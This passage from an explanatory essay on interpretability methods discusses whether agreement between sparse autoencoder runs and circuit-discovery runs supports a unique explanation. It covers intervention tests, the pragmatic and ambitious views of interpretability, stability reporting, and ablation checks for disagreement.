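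Two explanations that score equally on one test may still predict different results for an intervention. For example, the neuron discussed above could be computing either OR or AND. XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, so if this neuron computes one of the two, other neurons must compute the other. One intervention is to run the network with both inputs at 0 but set this neuron to 0.5, its value when one input is 1.

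If the neuron supplies OR, its new value indicates that at least one input is 1. The other neurons still indicate that the inputs aren't both 1, so the output should change to 1. If the neuron supplies AND, a value of 0.5 still means that the inputs aren't both 1, so the output should stay at 0. A single swap can therefore distinguish two interpretations that fit all the ordinary inputs equally well. Repeating the search would only have listed both again.

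This method cannot always single out one explanation, since 159 placements in the XOR network passed every swap. Even when agreement supports a conclusion, the support may be modest. Lehtinen argues that robustness across derivations confirms a theorem by strengthening indirect links to the evidence, not by giving it a high absolute probability.

### What researchers want from agreement

Song and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat consistency between SAE runs as an essential measure of quality, partly for practical reasons. If latents recur, researchers can reuse explanations from earlier SAEs, and others can reproduce circuits built from those latents. Consistency also matters when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders can't check its explanations against the data.

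They also argue that a unique set of features would require consistent runs. This is correct as long as the training method can find that set, but consistent runs haven't necessarily found it. Consistency is also weaker evidence when researchers choose training settings to increase it, as Song and colleagues did by selecting the configurations with the highest agreement.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. They regard finding features as dividing the space into useful categories, which can be divided again. On this view, two SAEs can both be useful even if they disagree, so there may be no need to choose between them.

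Their data support this as a description of current SAEs but don't rule out a best decomposition. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, and a loss with many local optima can still have a single lowest point that no run reached. The pragmatic view also doesn't suit every purpose. A useful but incomplete set of latents may be enough to steer a model, but it can't establish that the model will never lie, because the relevant feature might be missing.

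Song and colleagues reply that a pragmatic decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable. This is true for anyone who wants to build on earlier work. Stability may matter less for a single steering experiment, because the experimenter can check directly whether the chosen latent works.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view as one response to the number of explanations they counted. They cite a dispute over a method for aligning networks with algorithms. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. Both sides can be right because they wanted different things from an explanation. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. If every physicist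 used the Lagrangian formulation, their agreement would not be a reason to think it truer.

For readers who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards instead of more agreement. For example, an explanation might have to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving a component out.

In the variance study, Méloux and colleagues give agreement a more modest role. They want researchers to report circuits as statistical estimates and to routinely include bootstrap resampling and a measure of stability. This is the easiest position to defend because it doesn't require stable circuits to be correct. A stability score is like an opinion poll's margin of error, which measures how much the result would vary with another sample but not whether the question was misleading.

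These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of agreement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes pragmatic interpretability, which aims at safety interventions, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding. Only ambitious interpretability clearly needs a way to choose between explanations that work equally well, and agreement is less sufficient for it than for pragmatic interpretability.

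### What disagreement proves

If two runs return circuits that have different edges but answer the same question about a task and are equally faithful, the task has more than one circuit of that quality. Agreement between runs cannot prove that there is only one, because even if a hundred runs all return circuit A, there may be an equally good circuit B that the search never finds.

These conditions rule out comparing a zero-ablation circuit with a corrupted-prompt circuit, for example, or comparing unfaithful circuits such as the bootstrap circuits for IOI in the Llama models.

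Disagreement also doesn't show that A is wrong. A network may be able to do the task through either A or B. In that case, only the claim that A is the sole circuit would be false.

If the two SAEs have the same size and design, an analyst can help narrow down the cause by comparing their losses on the same new text. A clear difference would mean that at least one run stopped short of the best solution that training could find. Similar losses would suggest that the two dictionaries are equally good, at least by the training objective.

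With circuits, the analyst can increase the number of prompts. If the overlap keeps rising towards 1, most of the disagreement was sampling noise. If it levels off while both circuits stay faithful, the cause may be something like the order in which ACDC tests edges, which more prompts won't fix. The analyst can then ablate the edges found only in A, the edges found only in B, and both sets together. If the network can still do the task after losing either set but not after losing both, it has two routes, and a complete explanation must include both.
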